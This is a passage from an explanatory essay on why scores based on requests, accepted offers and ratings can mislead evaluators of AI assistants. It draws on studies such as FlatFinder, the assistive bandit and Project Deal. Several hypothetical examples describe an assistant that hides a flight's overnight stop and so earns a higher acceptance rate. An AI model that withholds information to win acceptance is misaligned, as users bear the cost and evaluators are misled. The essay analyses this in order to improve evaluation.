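Even when the system remembers earlier critiques, a user can stop critiquing too early. Someone who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life may see only machines that weigh about three kilograms. With no lighter one to compare, the person doesn't think to mention weight and settles for a heavy laptop. Viappiani and colleagues therefore add suggestions, which are options that fit the stated preferences less well than the best match but are likely to become the best if the user states one more preference.

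To choose them, the program gives each option a score.

1. It lists the rivals that already beat the option, meaning that they are at least as good on every stated preference and better on at least one. Option 4 costs 600 francs, so its rivals are the cheaper options 1 and 2.
2. For each feature the user has not mentioned, it estimates the chance, δ, that a preference about that feature would put the option ahead of all its rivals at once. Option 4 is unfurnished and both rivals are furnished, so a preference about furniture has an even chance of favouring it, and δ = 0.5. Its type also gets 0.5. It is 12 minutes closer than its nearest rival, distances in the list span 30 minutes, and the program treats wanting to be near and wanting to be far as equally likely, so for distance δ = 12 / (2 × 30) = 0.2.
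3. It multiplies each δ by P, the chance that the user cares about the feature at all. In the example P is 0.5 for every feature.
4. It combines the features into the chance that at least one of them lifts the option past its rivals, which is 1 − ∏(1 − Pδ). For option 4 this is 1 − (0.75 × 0.90 × 0.75), or about 0.494.
5. It suggests the option with the highest score. If there is room for more, it adds them one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases the chance that some suggestion will become best.

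With three types of housing, Viappiani and colleagues' general formula would set δ for housing type to one third, not one half, but option 4 would still come first. "Best" here means only that an option has the highest estimated chance that no other option will beat it on every count, because the program has no way to predict how much weight the user will give to a preference they haven't stated.

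Simpler rules lead to worse suggestions in this example. One is to show extremes, such as option 6, the closest to the university. But option 6 is expensive and furnished, so it makes a short walk look incompatible with everything else the student wants. Another is to show the option that differs most from option 1. That is option 5, which would introduce her to apartments, but option 3 is a cheaper apartment.

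In simulations, the scoring rule did far better than these alternatives. When each simulated user had nine preferences about nine features of different kinds, suggestions chosen by score brought out about 87% of the preferences, compared with 30% for extreme options, 18% for maximally different options and 5% for random ones. But Viappiani and colleagues had programmed these users to state a preference whenever doing so would make a displayed option best. The simulations therefore show that the rule finds such options. Testing whether people respond to them would require real users.

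### Two studies with students

The researchers built a website called FlatFinder, which searched real offers in a university housing database. One version showed the six best matches for the user's stated preferences, and the other showed the three best matches and three suggestions.

During the winter of 2004–2005, researchers recorded how 63 students used the site, which showed suggestions to only one of two groups. Both groups started with similar numbers of preferences, averaging 2.39 without suggestions and 2.23 with them, and both went through about three rounds of criticism. Students who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences, compared with 0.64 for those who didn't.

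A second study of 40 students measured whether they found the right flat, since more preferences are not necessarily better ones. Each student searched both with and without suggestions, then read all 100 offers in detail and said which flat they liked best. Among students who started without suggestions, 45% had found that flat after the first search, and 80% after searching again with suggestions. Among those who started with suggestions, 72% had found it after the first search, and 67% after searching again without them. The improvement of "up to 78%" in the paper's abstract is the relative increase from 45% to 80%, which includes any benefit of practice. Comparing the two groups' first searches, 45% against 72%, excludes that benefit but gives only a rough estimate because there were so few students.

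Suggestions could have helped in two ways. They could have prompted students to state preferences that led the program to the right flat, or the right flat could have been among the suggestions. Some of the evidence favours prompting. Students stated 5.8 preferences on average with suggestions and 4.8 without. Among those who missed their flat the first time, 83% of those who stated more preferences on the second search found it, compared with 45% of the rest. But a statistical test of whether the extra preferences accounted for the gain in accuracy was inconclusive (p = 0.14). Viappiani and colleagues think that suggestions also led students to state better preferences, which counting preferences would not show. To rule out the possibility that students just picked the right flat from the suggestions, an evaluator could make the suggested flats unavailable and see whether students still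 ended up closer to what they wanted.

The students also chose more expensive flats when they had suggestions, averaging about 570 francs compared with 532 without them. Viappiani and colleagues take the higher rent as a sign of satisfaction, since people pay more only for something they like better. It could also mean that the suggestions changed how much rent seemed reasonable.

FlatFinder could record preferences about only the ten features in its database. A language model removes that limit, because users can object to anything they can put into words. *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) describes MeetMate, a program that proposes meeting times and turns each complaint, made in ordinary language, into a constraint. A separate solver then looks for a time that satisfies all the constraints. In one of the paper's examples, someone realises they want a 15-minute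 break only after seeing more than two hours of meetings in a row, a preference that the designers of a fixed form might never have thought to include.

Lawless and colleagues conclude from a user study that participants constructed their preferences while evaluating the suggested times. But they use "construct" broadly. The person who wants a break might have said so immediately if asked, in which case the crowded calendar only reminded them of a preference they already had.

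### Reminder, information and decoy

A bad option can change what a user chooses just by changing what they believe, without revealing anything they like or dislike. The earlier example of the visitor who stays for tea until the friend also offers cocaine comes from *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), where the economist Amartya Sen used it to show that a menu can carry information.

Users also draw conclusions from the options an assistant offers. Suppose a user would accept the second hotel on a list, but the first has dreadful reviews, so the user concludes that the assistant doesn't check reviews and rejects both. An evaluator who records a dislike of the second hotel has mistaken a loss of trust for a preference. Flight A could have a similar effect if the user concludes from its low price that all cheap flights involve a night in an airport, and stops looking for a cheaper direct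 one.

A bad option can also distort a choice by making another option look good. The marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto demonstrated this in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982), using products such as cars, beers and restaurants. They took two options, one cheaper and one better, and added a decoy that was worse than one of them in every respect but better than the other in some respect. Almost nobody chose the decoy, but more people chose the option that beat it. This result, now known as the attraction effect, contradicts a basic assumption of many models of choice, that adding an option can never increase the share of people who choose an existing one.

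Flight A is not a decoy of this kind because it is the cheapest of the three, so neither B nor C beats it on both price and departure time. A decoy for flight C would be a flight D that costs $395 and leaves at 8:00. C is cheaper than D and leaves later, so it beats D on both. B is also cheaper than D but leaves earlier, so it beats D only on price.

Later researchers disagreed about how common the effect is. Trueblood and colleagues found it in 2013 even when people were only judging which rectangle was largest. In 2018, Spektor, Kellen and Hotaling used a similar task and found the reverse: the decoy drove people away from the option it resembled. Frederick, Lee and Baskin, in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), ran many experiments with consumer products and concluded that the effect depends on describing every feature with a number. It mostly disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw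 a photograph of a hotel room. Yang and Lynn, also in 2014, tried to produce it 91 times and got a reliable effect in only 11. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that people must easily see that one option beats the decoy, and must not already have a strong preference between the two options other than the decoy.

Evaluators shouldn't assume that every poor option in a list makes users more likely to choose a similar, better one. But the effect has appeared most often in displays like an assistant's table of flight prices and times, and it should affect users who have no settled view of early departures.

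Suppose an evaluator shows some users flights B and C, shows others B, C and D, and finds that more people choose C when D is present. All three effects could produce this result. D may have reminded people that departure times vary and that they hate getting up early. They may have learned from D that a later flight normally costs about $395, which makes C look like a bargain. Or D may have acted as a decoy. The evaluator can tell these explanations apart by giving slightly different versions of the task to more groups of comparable users.

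| Change to the task | If D was a reminder | If D was information | If D was a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave D out, but first ask whether departure time matters | C gains anyway | C does not gain | C does not gain |
| Show everyone the normal fares beforehand | D still helps C | D no longer helps C | D still helps C |
| Replace D with E, which costs $350 and leaves at 5:30 | C gains | B gains | B gains |
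| Later, offer a different trip with no D or E | More people still pay to leave later | The effect depends on what they now think fares are | The effect fades |

Flight E costs more than B and leaves earlier, so it could make B look better, as D could for C. E should also remind people of early mornings at least as strongly as D does, so people should move away from B if E acts as a reminder and towards B if it acts as a decoy. Replacing D with E also helps detect another habit that Sen discusses, avoiding an option because of its position on the menu, as a polite guest avoids the largest slice of cake. An employee who never books the most expensive flight would choose B over C, then switch to C when D is added. With E on the list instead, C is still the most expensive, so the employee stays with B.

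The effects can occur together, and then the results will be mixed. The test also measures groups, so it can't show what happened to one user. The evaluator has more evidence when a user explains a rejection. If the user says "Not an overnight stop," the assistant can check this by offering another journey with an overnight stop, at a different price and on a different route. If the user refuses that too, flight A probably revealed a real dislike of overnight stops.

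### The replacement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT and retired several older models there, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. The programmer Simon Willison read the reactions on Reddit the next day. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025), he called the loss of GPT-4o the single biggest complaint in a question-and-answer session with OpenAI's staff.

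Many people complained about GPT-5's tone. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reports that subscribers said GPT-4o matched how they communicated and worked, and that some thought of it as a companion. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human.

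Within days, OpenAI let paying subscribers use GPT-4o again. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to the people who liked them, though he said GPT-5 performed better in most ways (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*). By 13 August, GPT-4o was again available by default to all paying users, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Later that month he admitted that OpenAI had botched the launch. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) attributes the backlash to GPT-5's colder persona.

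This may be flight A on a large scale. People may have used a warm model for months without thinking about its warmth until a colder one made them notice it. The complaints partly support this, because many named a feature. A user who says "it's colder" has identified something that another model could have or lack, much like a user who says "not an overnight stop".

But Altman's admission is about what OpenAI knew. Some users may have been well aware that they liked GPT-4o's manner but never had a reason to say so. The episode is much better evidence that OpenAI misjudged what its users valued than that the users learned something about themselves.

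Loss aversion could also explain much of the anger. People generally mind losing something more than they would have enjoyed gaining it. If that was the main cause, people who had started with GPT-5 and been forced to switch to GPT-4o would have complained just as much, perhaps that the replacement was too effusive. OpenAI also made the change without warning and gave users no choice, so some people may have been objecting to how the company treated them.

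Someone attached to GPT-4o may want that particular model because of the conversations they have had with it, and an equally warm replacement would not satisfy them. This is a real preference, though not one for warmth, and they may well discover it only when the model is gone. Because it formed through use, an evaluator could not have found it by showing both models to new users. In *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, Heath (2025) reports that Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, attributed users' reaction both to the difficulty of change and to the strong feelings people can have about a model's personality.

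Public complaints cannot show how much each cause contributed. The people who posted were a self-selected minority, and the launch changed several things at once. ChatGPT began using a router to choose between two models for each query, and some users complained about the quality of the answers as well as their tone. In a controlled comparison, new users would try both models in random order without knowing which was which. If most of them came to prefer GPT-4o's manner whichever model they tried first, loss aversion could not be the reason. Existing users could try an unfamiliar model with GPT-4o's manner but a different name. If they were content with it, they had wanted the warmth. If they still asked for GPT-4o, they were probably attached to the model itself.

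OpenAI said it would watch how many people used GPT-4o before deciding when to retire it. Usage figures show whether people keep choosing a model, but not whether they do so out of habit, attachment or a liking for its tone. When the company moved to retire GPT-4o in early 2026, users protested again (Fortune, 2026). Six months with both models available had not changed their minds. That makes it less likely that the first protest was only shock at a sudden change, though the people who still cared enough to protest were also the most likely to be attached to the model.

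## Why scores based on stated requests and accepted offers can mislead

An AI assistant can score well because it served the user well or because the user never learned enough to object. Scores based on the user's original request or the offer the user accepted can't distinguish these cases.

1. The evaluator takes the target from the user's request, or infers it from what the user chose in the offered set.
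2. In many tasks, the user's preferences are still incomplete when they make the request or the choice.
3. What the assistant asks, shows and leaves out affects which preferences the user forms.

An assistant influences the gaps in its users' preferences, so it can sometimes earn a better score by telling users less. If those gaps were unrelated to the assistant, they would make every assistant's score less precise to about the same degree.

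### What the wrong flight costs

Suppose that for the user who wants a flight under $400 arriving before noon, an overnight stop is as bad as paying another $200, and a 6:00 departure is as bad as paying another $80. Each flight's full cost to this user is its fare plus whichever of these amounts apply.

| Flight | Fare | Cost of the overnight stop | Cost of the 6:00 departure | Full cost | Loss compared with C |
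|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $290 | $200 | – | $490 | $105 |
| B | $340 | – | $80 | $420 | $35 |
| C | $385 | – | – | $385 | $0 |

An assistant that books the cheapest flight that matches the request will choose A. It will have met every condition the user stated, but cost the user $105.

A second assistant offers only A and B. The user compares $490 with $420 and picks B, and the evaluator records a success. The log doesn't include C, so nobody can tell from it that the user has lost $35.

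A third assistant offers all three flights but leaves the overnight stop out of its summary. The user now thinks flight A costs $290, so they accept it and lose $105.

The loss has two parts. Write K(x) for the full cost of flight x and x̂ for the flight the user takes. Then

loss = [K(x̂) − lowest K among the flights offered] + [lowest K among the flights offered − lowest K among all flights].

The first part of the loss comes from the user choosing badly among the offers, and the second from the lack of a better offer. The second assistant's $35 loss comes entirely from the lack of a better offer, and the third assistant's $105 loss entirely from a bad choice. An assistant that offered only A and B and also hid the overnight stop would cause a loss of $70 from the bad choice plus $35 from the lack of a better offer. Counting accepted offers does not measure either part.

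Counting accepted offers can even favour the worse assistant. Suppose two assistants offer one flight at a time, starting with the cheapest. One describes each flight fully, so the user refuses A and B and takes C. The other doesn't mention that A has an overnight stop, and the user takes A at once. The second assistant scores higher, with an acceptance rate of 100% against one in three, even though it has cost the user $105 and the first has cost the user nothing.

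People often come up with dollar values like these on the spot, so an evaluator shouldn't trust the exact figures, but some of the verdicts don't depend on them. C is better than A for anyone who would pay more than $95 to avoid an overnight stop, which includes a user who says $200 one day and $130 the next. The verdict on B is less certain, because it changes if the user would pay less than $45 to avoid the early start. If they would pay only $30, B's total cost, including the inconvenience, is $370. That makes B the best of the three, so the assistant that offered only A and B did no harm.

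### Where the target comes from

The first premise is true by definition of the two scores. Rubrics and simulated users provide other targets, but these are usually just as fixed. *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel assistants, compares six earlier benchmarks in which an assistant has to talk to the user. All six include preferences that the user already has but hasn't mentioned, but none includes a preference that forms only when the assistant brings up a new fact, such as when a user sees a fare that includes checked luggage and realises they need it.

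Accepted offers are better evidence in some situations than in others. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes the preferences that would explain a person's actions from those that represent the person's actual interests. It lists five factors that make the two more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose consequences come at different times.

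A flight booking can involve all five conditions. The choice is passive if the assistant books its first suggestion unless the user objects, and complex if there are forty fares with different baggage rules. The user may never have caught a 6:00 flight, and an airline may have paid for a prominent position. The consequences also come at different times, since the user pays the fare today but gets up at three in the morning next month. None of these conditions applies when someone accepts the same train home that they have taken for years, so an evaluator can reasonably count that acceptance as a success.

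### Which preferences people have when asked

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) tested the second premise with 25 people, who imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI assistant's help. Each person answered questions about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. Anyone unsure what they wanted could ask for examples or a technical explanation, then answer again.

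Nobody answered all ten questions without help. Some participants (56%) used only examples or only explanations, and the other 44% used both. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everyone, so an evaluator couldn't have predicted from the feature alone who would need help with it.

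The study is better evidence that people start with gaps in their preferences than that they later fill them. Saracay and colleagues counted any answer that wasn't blank as a preference, and people often produce an opinion when a form has a space for one. Some participants may have asked for examples out of curiosity. None of them bought or wore a sweater, so they never found out whether their answers were right. But sweaters are familiar, and 28% of participants said they knew them very well, so gaps are probably at least as common when people shop for things they have never bought.

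One objection is that many tasks leave no gap between what users ask for and what they want. Someone who asks for the capital of France wants one answer, and a checker can verify it. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough idea of how common such requests are. It used GPT-4o to sort 3,580 queries into overlapping categories. The queries came from five sets used to test language models, most of them from Chatbot Arena. About 27% needed a specific, concise answer, 76% allowed many different detailed answers, and 18% lacked essential information. Three language models agreed that 1,881 queries, or 53%, needed more context.

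So the objection is right about a large share of requests. The figures also don't measure how many users had undiscovered preferences. A person who asks for the best team in "the league" knows which league they mean, and someone who asks for a summary of recent research may be happy with any competent one. Most of these queries came from chatbots and benchmarks in use by 2024, so the shares may differ for assistants that carry out long tasks.

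Even a preference the user could easily have stated can make a score misleading if it is left out. Malaviya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether coffee is good for you and a model that replies with its benefits, which is a poor answer for someone with certain health conditions. Giving evaluators invented details about the person asking, such as whether they had high blood pressure, reversed the ranking of some pairs of models.

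A request is enough to score against if the user would be equally happy with every result that satisfies it. This is true of a request for the capital of France, but not of the flight request, since A, B and C all satisfy it but differ by up to $105 in full cost. A programmer who asks an assistant to make a failing test pass has given a precise condition, but may still prefer a fix that changes two lines to one that changes forty files. An evaluator can check a type of task by producing several results that meet the request and asking users whether they care which one they get.

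### What the assistant leaves out

The third premise has some evidence from real people. In the FlatFinder study, students who saw suggestions added more than twice as many preferences as those who didn't. The sweater study is also evidence for the premise, if its participants' answers were genuine preferences.

Saracay and colleagues also used simulated shoppers to study how often assistants miss the chance to help. A shopper's preference state is the set of features on which they have formed a preference so far. A feature enters this set only if the assistant brings it up in a suitable way. At the end, the assistant recommends five items and the shopper picks one. Team accuracy is how often the shopper picks the item that suits them.

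Assistants often gave incomplete descriptions of the items they showed, repeating features the shopper had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced these with complete descriptions, using GPT-4.1 mini, the share of the shopper's preferences that had formed by the end rose from 44% to 61%, and team accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. The model was the same, so the improvement came from what the shoppers read.

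Saracay and colleagues wrote the rule by which simulated shoppers learn, so this result can't show that people learn the same way. It does show that the assistants left out a lot, though a real shopper might ignore most of a complete description, since the clothing catalogue has 77 features.

An assistant's omissions can also lead the user to a worse final choice, as when the user accepted flight A without knowing about the overnight stop. The researchers tested this by repeating only the last step, in which the shopper picks from the report, with a complete report instead of the assistant's. Accuracy rose clearly for one of the five models and slightly for two others. It rose further when the shoppers also knew all their own preferences. For four of the five models, preferences the shopper hadn't learned during the conversation reduced accuracy more than faults in the report did.

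### Requests from someone who is still learning

An assistant that sees only a user's choices will misread them if it assumes the user already knows what they like. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied this mathematically in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*.

In the ordinary multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines, or "arms", which pay out at different unknown rates. Each pull of one arm is a missed chance to pull another, so the gambler has to balance trying new arms against using the best one found so far. Regret is how much less the gambler can expect to win than someone who always pulled the best arm. If the best arm pays 0.8 on average and the gambler pulls an arm that pays 0.5 ten times, those pulls add 10 × 0.3 = 3 to the regret.

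Chan and colleagues add a robot that tries to help. Each round has three steps.

1. The person asks for an arm, based on what each arm has paid so far.
2. The robot pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The person finds out which arm the robot pulled and what it paid.

The robot observes only the person's requests, not the rewards from the arms, much as a travel assistant may have a record of someone's bookings but not of how the trips went.

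If the person already knows which arm is best and only makes occasional random slips, the robot can simply pull whichever arm the person has asked for most often, and it will make only a finite number of mistakes on average. But the same robot can fail permanently when the person is still learning.

A traveller might know that their usual airline gives them a good trip half the time, but not that a new airline would do so 80% of the time. They try the new airline once and have a bad trip, which happens one time in five. If they always ask for the airline with the better average so far, they go back to the usual one. Once the assistant also settles on the usual airline, the traveller gets no new evidence about the new one and never asks for it again. After a hundred bookings, the log looks like strong loyalty to the usual airline, although 99 of those bookings followed from a single bad trip.

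Chan and colleagues prove that a different robot can help this traveller. It sometimes chooses the neglected airline unasked, but less and less often, and otherwise follows the traveller's most common request. The traveller's averages become accurate, their requests come to favour the better airline, and the average loss per trip falls towards zero. A real assistant would need permission to book an airline the user hadn't asked for, but it could suggest one.

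The researchers then ran simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, in which programs using five different learning strategies played the person. First they estimated the arms' payoffs from five of the person's requests, wrongly assuming that the person already knew the best arm. For three of the five strategies, the estimate was worse than the one they had started with. Next, using the same assumption, they trained robots to help the person. For four of the five strategies, the person did worse with the robot than alone.

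A person who learns well alone is not always the easiest to help. Someone using a strategy called win-stay-lose-shift asks for the same arm again after a payoff and a random different one after a failure. Alone, this strategy performs badly because it abandons good arms after a single loss. But the robot can infer from each request whether the last pull paid off, so it can do all the learning itself. With a robot that understood the strategy, these players had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. Across the strategies and their variants, the more a person's early requests revealed about which arm was best, the better the person and robot did together. A user who complains as soon as something disappoints them is easier to help for the same reason.

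In another version of the game, the robot chose in each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person pull one. Robots trained to help someone still learning about the arms typically started by trying them evenly, so that the person could find out what each was like. They then watched what the person chose before acting on it. Robots trained to help someone who already knew the best arm skipped the first stage. An evaluator could likewise wait until users have tried the alternatives before treating their choices as preferences.

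The simulated strategies are much simpler than the ones people use. Each arm also has a fixed value that the person experiences immediately, so the model covers preferences that people have yet to discover but not ones they construct during use. Robots trained to expect one strategy sometimes made things worse for people who followed another, so it isn't enough to know that the user is learning.

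Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022), the user's estimate of an item improves only after experience with similar items, and the model allows many ways of learning. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021) studies a system that observes only whether the user accepted each recommendation. It concludes that no method lets such a system match one that observes how good the items were.

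### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 trial in which the company's AI assistant, Claude, traded on behalf of 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their Claude agent to negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals with one another on Slack without consulting the employees again. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

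One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic calls this an uncannily accurate model of his preferences, though it says a person probably wouldn't have bought the same board twice. Owning the first snowboard was good evidence that he liked that model but not that he wanted a second, which the agent could have quickly checked by asking him. An evaluator who counted completed deals would have counted this one like any other. The acceptance didn't reveal his preference, because the agent accepted the offer for him.

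The experiment also included a hidden comparison between two models. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The table compares the results of people who had Opus with those of people who had Haiku. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the model had no effect.

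| Measure | Result with the stronger model | p |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |
| People who ranked its results higher | 17 of 28 | 0.345 |

Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in the other, 11 ranked the weaker model's results higher (last row). Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average ratings were 4.05 for the stronger model and 4.06 for the weaker one.

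Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model got worse deals and didn't seem to notice. This interpretation assumes that price is the true measure of a deal and that the rankings reflect a failure to notice the difference.

Price is a good measure for sales. The same person's broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one, and almost any seller would prefer $65. (One participant might have been an exception, since he said he wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler".) Price is much less useful for purchases because, like the number of deals, it leaves out whether the buyer wanted the item. Paying $2.45 less for a second snowboard is not much of a benefit if the buyer didn't want a second one.

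A ranking can reflect the unwanted snowboard as well as the price. Participants saw the results of all four markets before ranking them, so they could compare them. Some may have noticed that the weaker model got lower prices and still preferred what it had bought. The median price was only $12, so a few dollars' difference could easily matter less than getting the right item.

But 28 people are too few to settle whether people preferred one of the models. At least 20 would have had to favour the same model for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A result of 17 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%, so the rankings don't show that people were indifferent between the models. Participants also completed the survey before the exchange, when they had only descriptions of the items to rank, so the rankings couldn't reflect any preferences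 they would discover by using them.

With many more participants, an evaluator could use price to compare sales of the same item and rankings to compare whole bundles. Asking participants to rank the bundles again a month after the exchange would show whether their first rankings were right.

### Whether errors average out

One defence of ordinary scores is that individual mistakes don't matter much in a large sample. Some users accept a flight they will regret and others refuse one they would have liked, but on this view, with enough users, the better assistant will still score higher.

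Averaging does work for some errors. Suppose assistant i's average score is

sᵢ = vᵢ + bᵢ + eᵢ,

where vᵢ is how well it really serves users, bᵢ is the part of the score that comes from what its users haven't learned, and eᵢ is random error, such as users clicking the wrong button. As the number of users grows, eᵢ shrinks towards zero, but bᵢ stays the same size. It drops out of a comparison only if it is equal for both assistants.

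If two assistants show the same options and describe them equally well, bᵢ may well be nearly equal for both, and comparing their acceptance rates is fair. If one assistant omits overnight stops and the other mentions them, the comparison is unfair. A thousand users like the one in the example would all accept flight A from the assistant that omits them, and lose $105,000 in total. Randomly assigning users to the assistants makes the two groups alike at the start, but the assistants can still teach them different amounts.

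People's mistakes about what they like also tend to be underestimates. In Delaney and colleagues' experiment with imaginary fruits, most of the participants' lasting mistakes were of this kind. They were more likely never to learn about fruits that were rarely on sale, had looked unpromising at first, or appeared beside more attractive ones. Participants with smaller budgets or fewer rounds also left more fruits untried. If real tastes work like these artificial ones, scores based on choices will be too harsh on assistants that offer rare or unpromising things the user would like, and least reliable for users with little money or time to experiment.

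### Whether a hidden goal solves the problem

An evaluator can avoid depending on requests and choices by simulating users with hidden goals. If the program playing the user counts an overnight stop as a $200 loss, the evaluator can calculate the user's loss exactly, whatever the user asked for or accepted. This method works well for unspoken and unnoticed preferences. It can also work for undiscovered ones if the program withholds them until the assistant shows the user something relevant, as *ACCORD* does.

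Saracay and colleagues take each simulated shopper's hidden goal from a real person's history. For films and books, the goal is the last one the person rated at least four out of five. For clothes, it is the last item the person bought. Like a stated request, that choice depended on what the person had been shown and the preferences they had formed by then. If they never noticed a sweater they would have liked better, the benchmark will mark an assistant wrong for finding it.

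Hidden goals can also make learning look safer than it is. In the travel tasks in *ACCORD*, a language model writes each preference that forms during the conversation so that the best option satisfies it and the three closest alternatives don't. Mentioning the relevant feature therefore always moves the user towards the best option. Bringing up a feature can also distract real users from something more important, or act as a decoy.

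A constructed preference is harder still, because it has no content for the designers to write down in advance. For *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a simulated user for writing and drawing tasks. They say that they model discovery and not construction, so an assistant can bring out only the wishes the simulated user already leans towards.

A program with one fixed goal can't represent the user in the earlier example, who would pay the extra $45 for flight C if the first fare they saw was $800, but not if it was $250. The designers could let the value of the later departure depend on which fare came first, but then each assistant would help set the goal the evaluator measures it against. An assistant that showed the $800 fare first would make C the right flight, one that showed the $250 fare first would make B the right flight, and both would score perfectly.

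## How ratings, votes and grading change the standard being measured

An evaluator who doesn't trust requests or bookings can ask people to judge an assistant's answers instead. People can rate one answer, vote between two, or grade many against a list of criteria. But they also form preferences while judging, and the method affects which preferences they form.

### What people notice only in a comparison

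Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were music students looking for a second-hand music dictionary. Some saw only dictionary A, some saw only dictionary B, and the rest saw both. They all said how much they would pay. The online essay collection *Read the Sequences* gives the average prices.

| Dictionary | Entries | Condition | Price when seen alone | Price when seen together |
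|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | Like new | $24 | $19 |
| B | 20,000 | Torn cover | $20 | $27 |

Students who saw both dictionaries valued B at $8 more than A. Among students who saw only one, B was valued at $4 less. The $4 gap alone could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the reversal almost certainly isn't (p < 0.001).

Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Students who see only one dictionary therefore judge it mostly by the condition of its cover. More generally, the evaluability hypothesis holds that comparing options gives more influence to features that are hard to judge in isolation and less to those that are easy to judge.

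Hsee then tested the hypothesis on 112 students who imagined hiring a programmer to use a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw only one candidate rated how clear an idea they had of what each figure meant, on a scale from 1 to 4, and averaged 3.7 for the grades and 2.1 for the programs. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one a higher salary, $33,200 against $31,200. Those who saw one candidate offered $26,800 to the experienced one and $32,700 to the one with better grades.

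The students presumably wanted more entries all along, and learned from the second dictionary only that 20,000 was a lot. Other information can also show whether a number is high. In an example from Hsee and colleagues, two applicants have exam scores of 610 and 590. Someone who sees one applicant at a time and knows only that higher scores are better will judge them about equally. If that person also knows that the average is 600, one applicant looks good and the other bad, but if the average is 500, both look good.

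Some features of a flight are easier to judge on their own than others. A fare of $340 on an unfamiliar route is hard to call high or low, but an overnight stop is plainly unpleasant. A user who sees only flight A will probably judge it by the overnight stop. When the user can compare it with flight B, flight A's $50 saving also starts to count.

### Votes, ratings and ordinary use

Visitors to Chatbot Arena see two answers before they vote, but assistant users usually see only one. Voters may therefore give more weight than users would to features that are hard to judge from a single answer.

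Suppose someone asks which medicines to avoid with a new prescription. One assistant lists four in tidy prose, and another lists eight in a clumsy table. A user who sees only the list of four can't tell that it is incomplete, and may rate it higher than another user rates the list of eight. A voter who sees both will probably notice the missing medicines. The vote is the better measure here, because the omission can hurt the user even if they don't notice it.

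A comparison can also exaggerate small differences. If one answer is 20 words shorter and otherwise just as good, a voter who has to pick one may decide based on length, even though either answer would serve a user equally well.

Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) describes two candidates for Congress, an example that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein collected. One would create 5,000 jobs but has a conviction for a minor offence. The other would create 1,000 jobs and has no convictions. People tend to favour the second candidate when they judge each separately and the first when they compare them. Comparing the candidates makes the number of jobs easier to judge, but it may also lead people to overlook a conviction they would otherwise take seriously.

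Judging options separately sometimes gives results that are hard to defend. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. The larger set included the same 24 pieces, so its owner could throw away the broken ones and still have more. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one.

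Votes and ratings also require different types of answers. Hsee and colleagues distinguish the evaluation mode (whether people see options together or alone) from the evaluation scale (the type of answer they give). The students who priced dictionaries used one scale throughout, so only the mode could have reversed their preferences. The gamblers who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other expressed different preferences on two scales, which violates procedure invariance.

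Many comparisons of ratings with rankings also change whether people see the options together or one at a time. In an experiment that Hsee and colleagues describe, people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. When they compared two settlements, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% gave the equal split the higher rating. The reversal could have come from seeing the settlements together, from choosing instead of rating, or from both.

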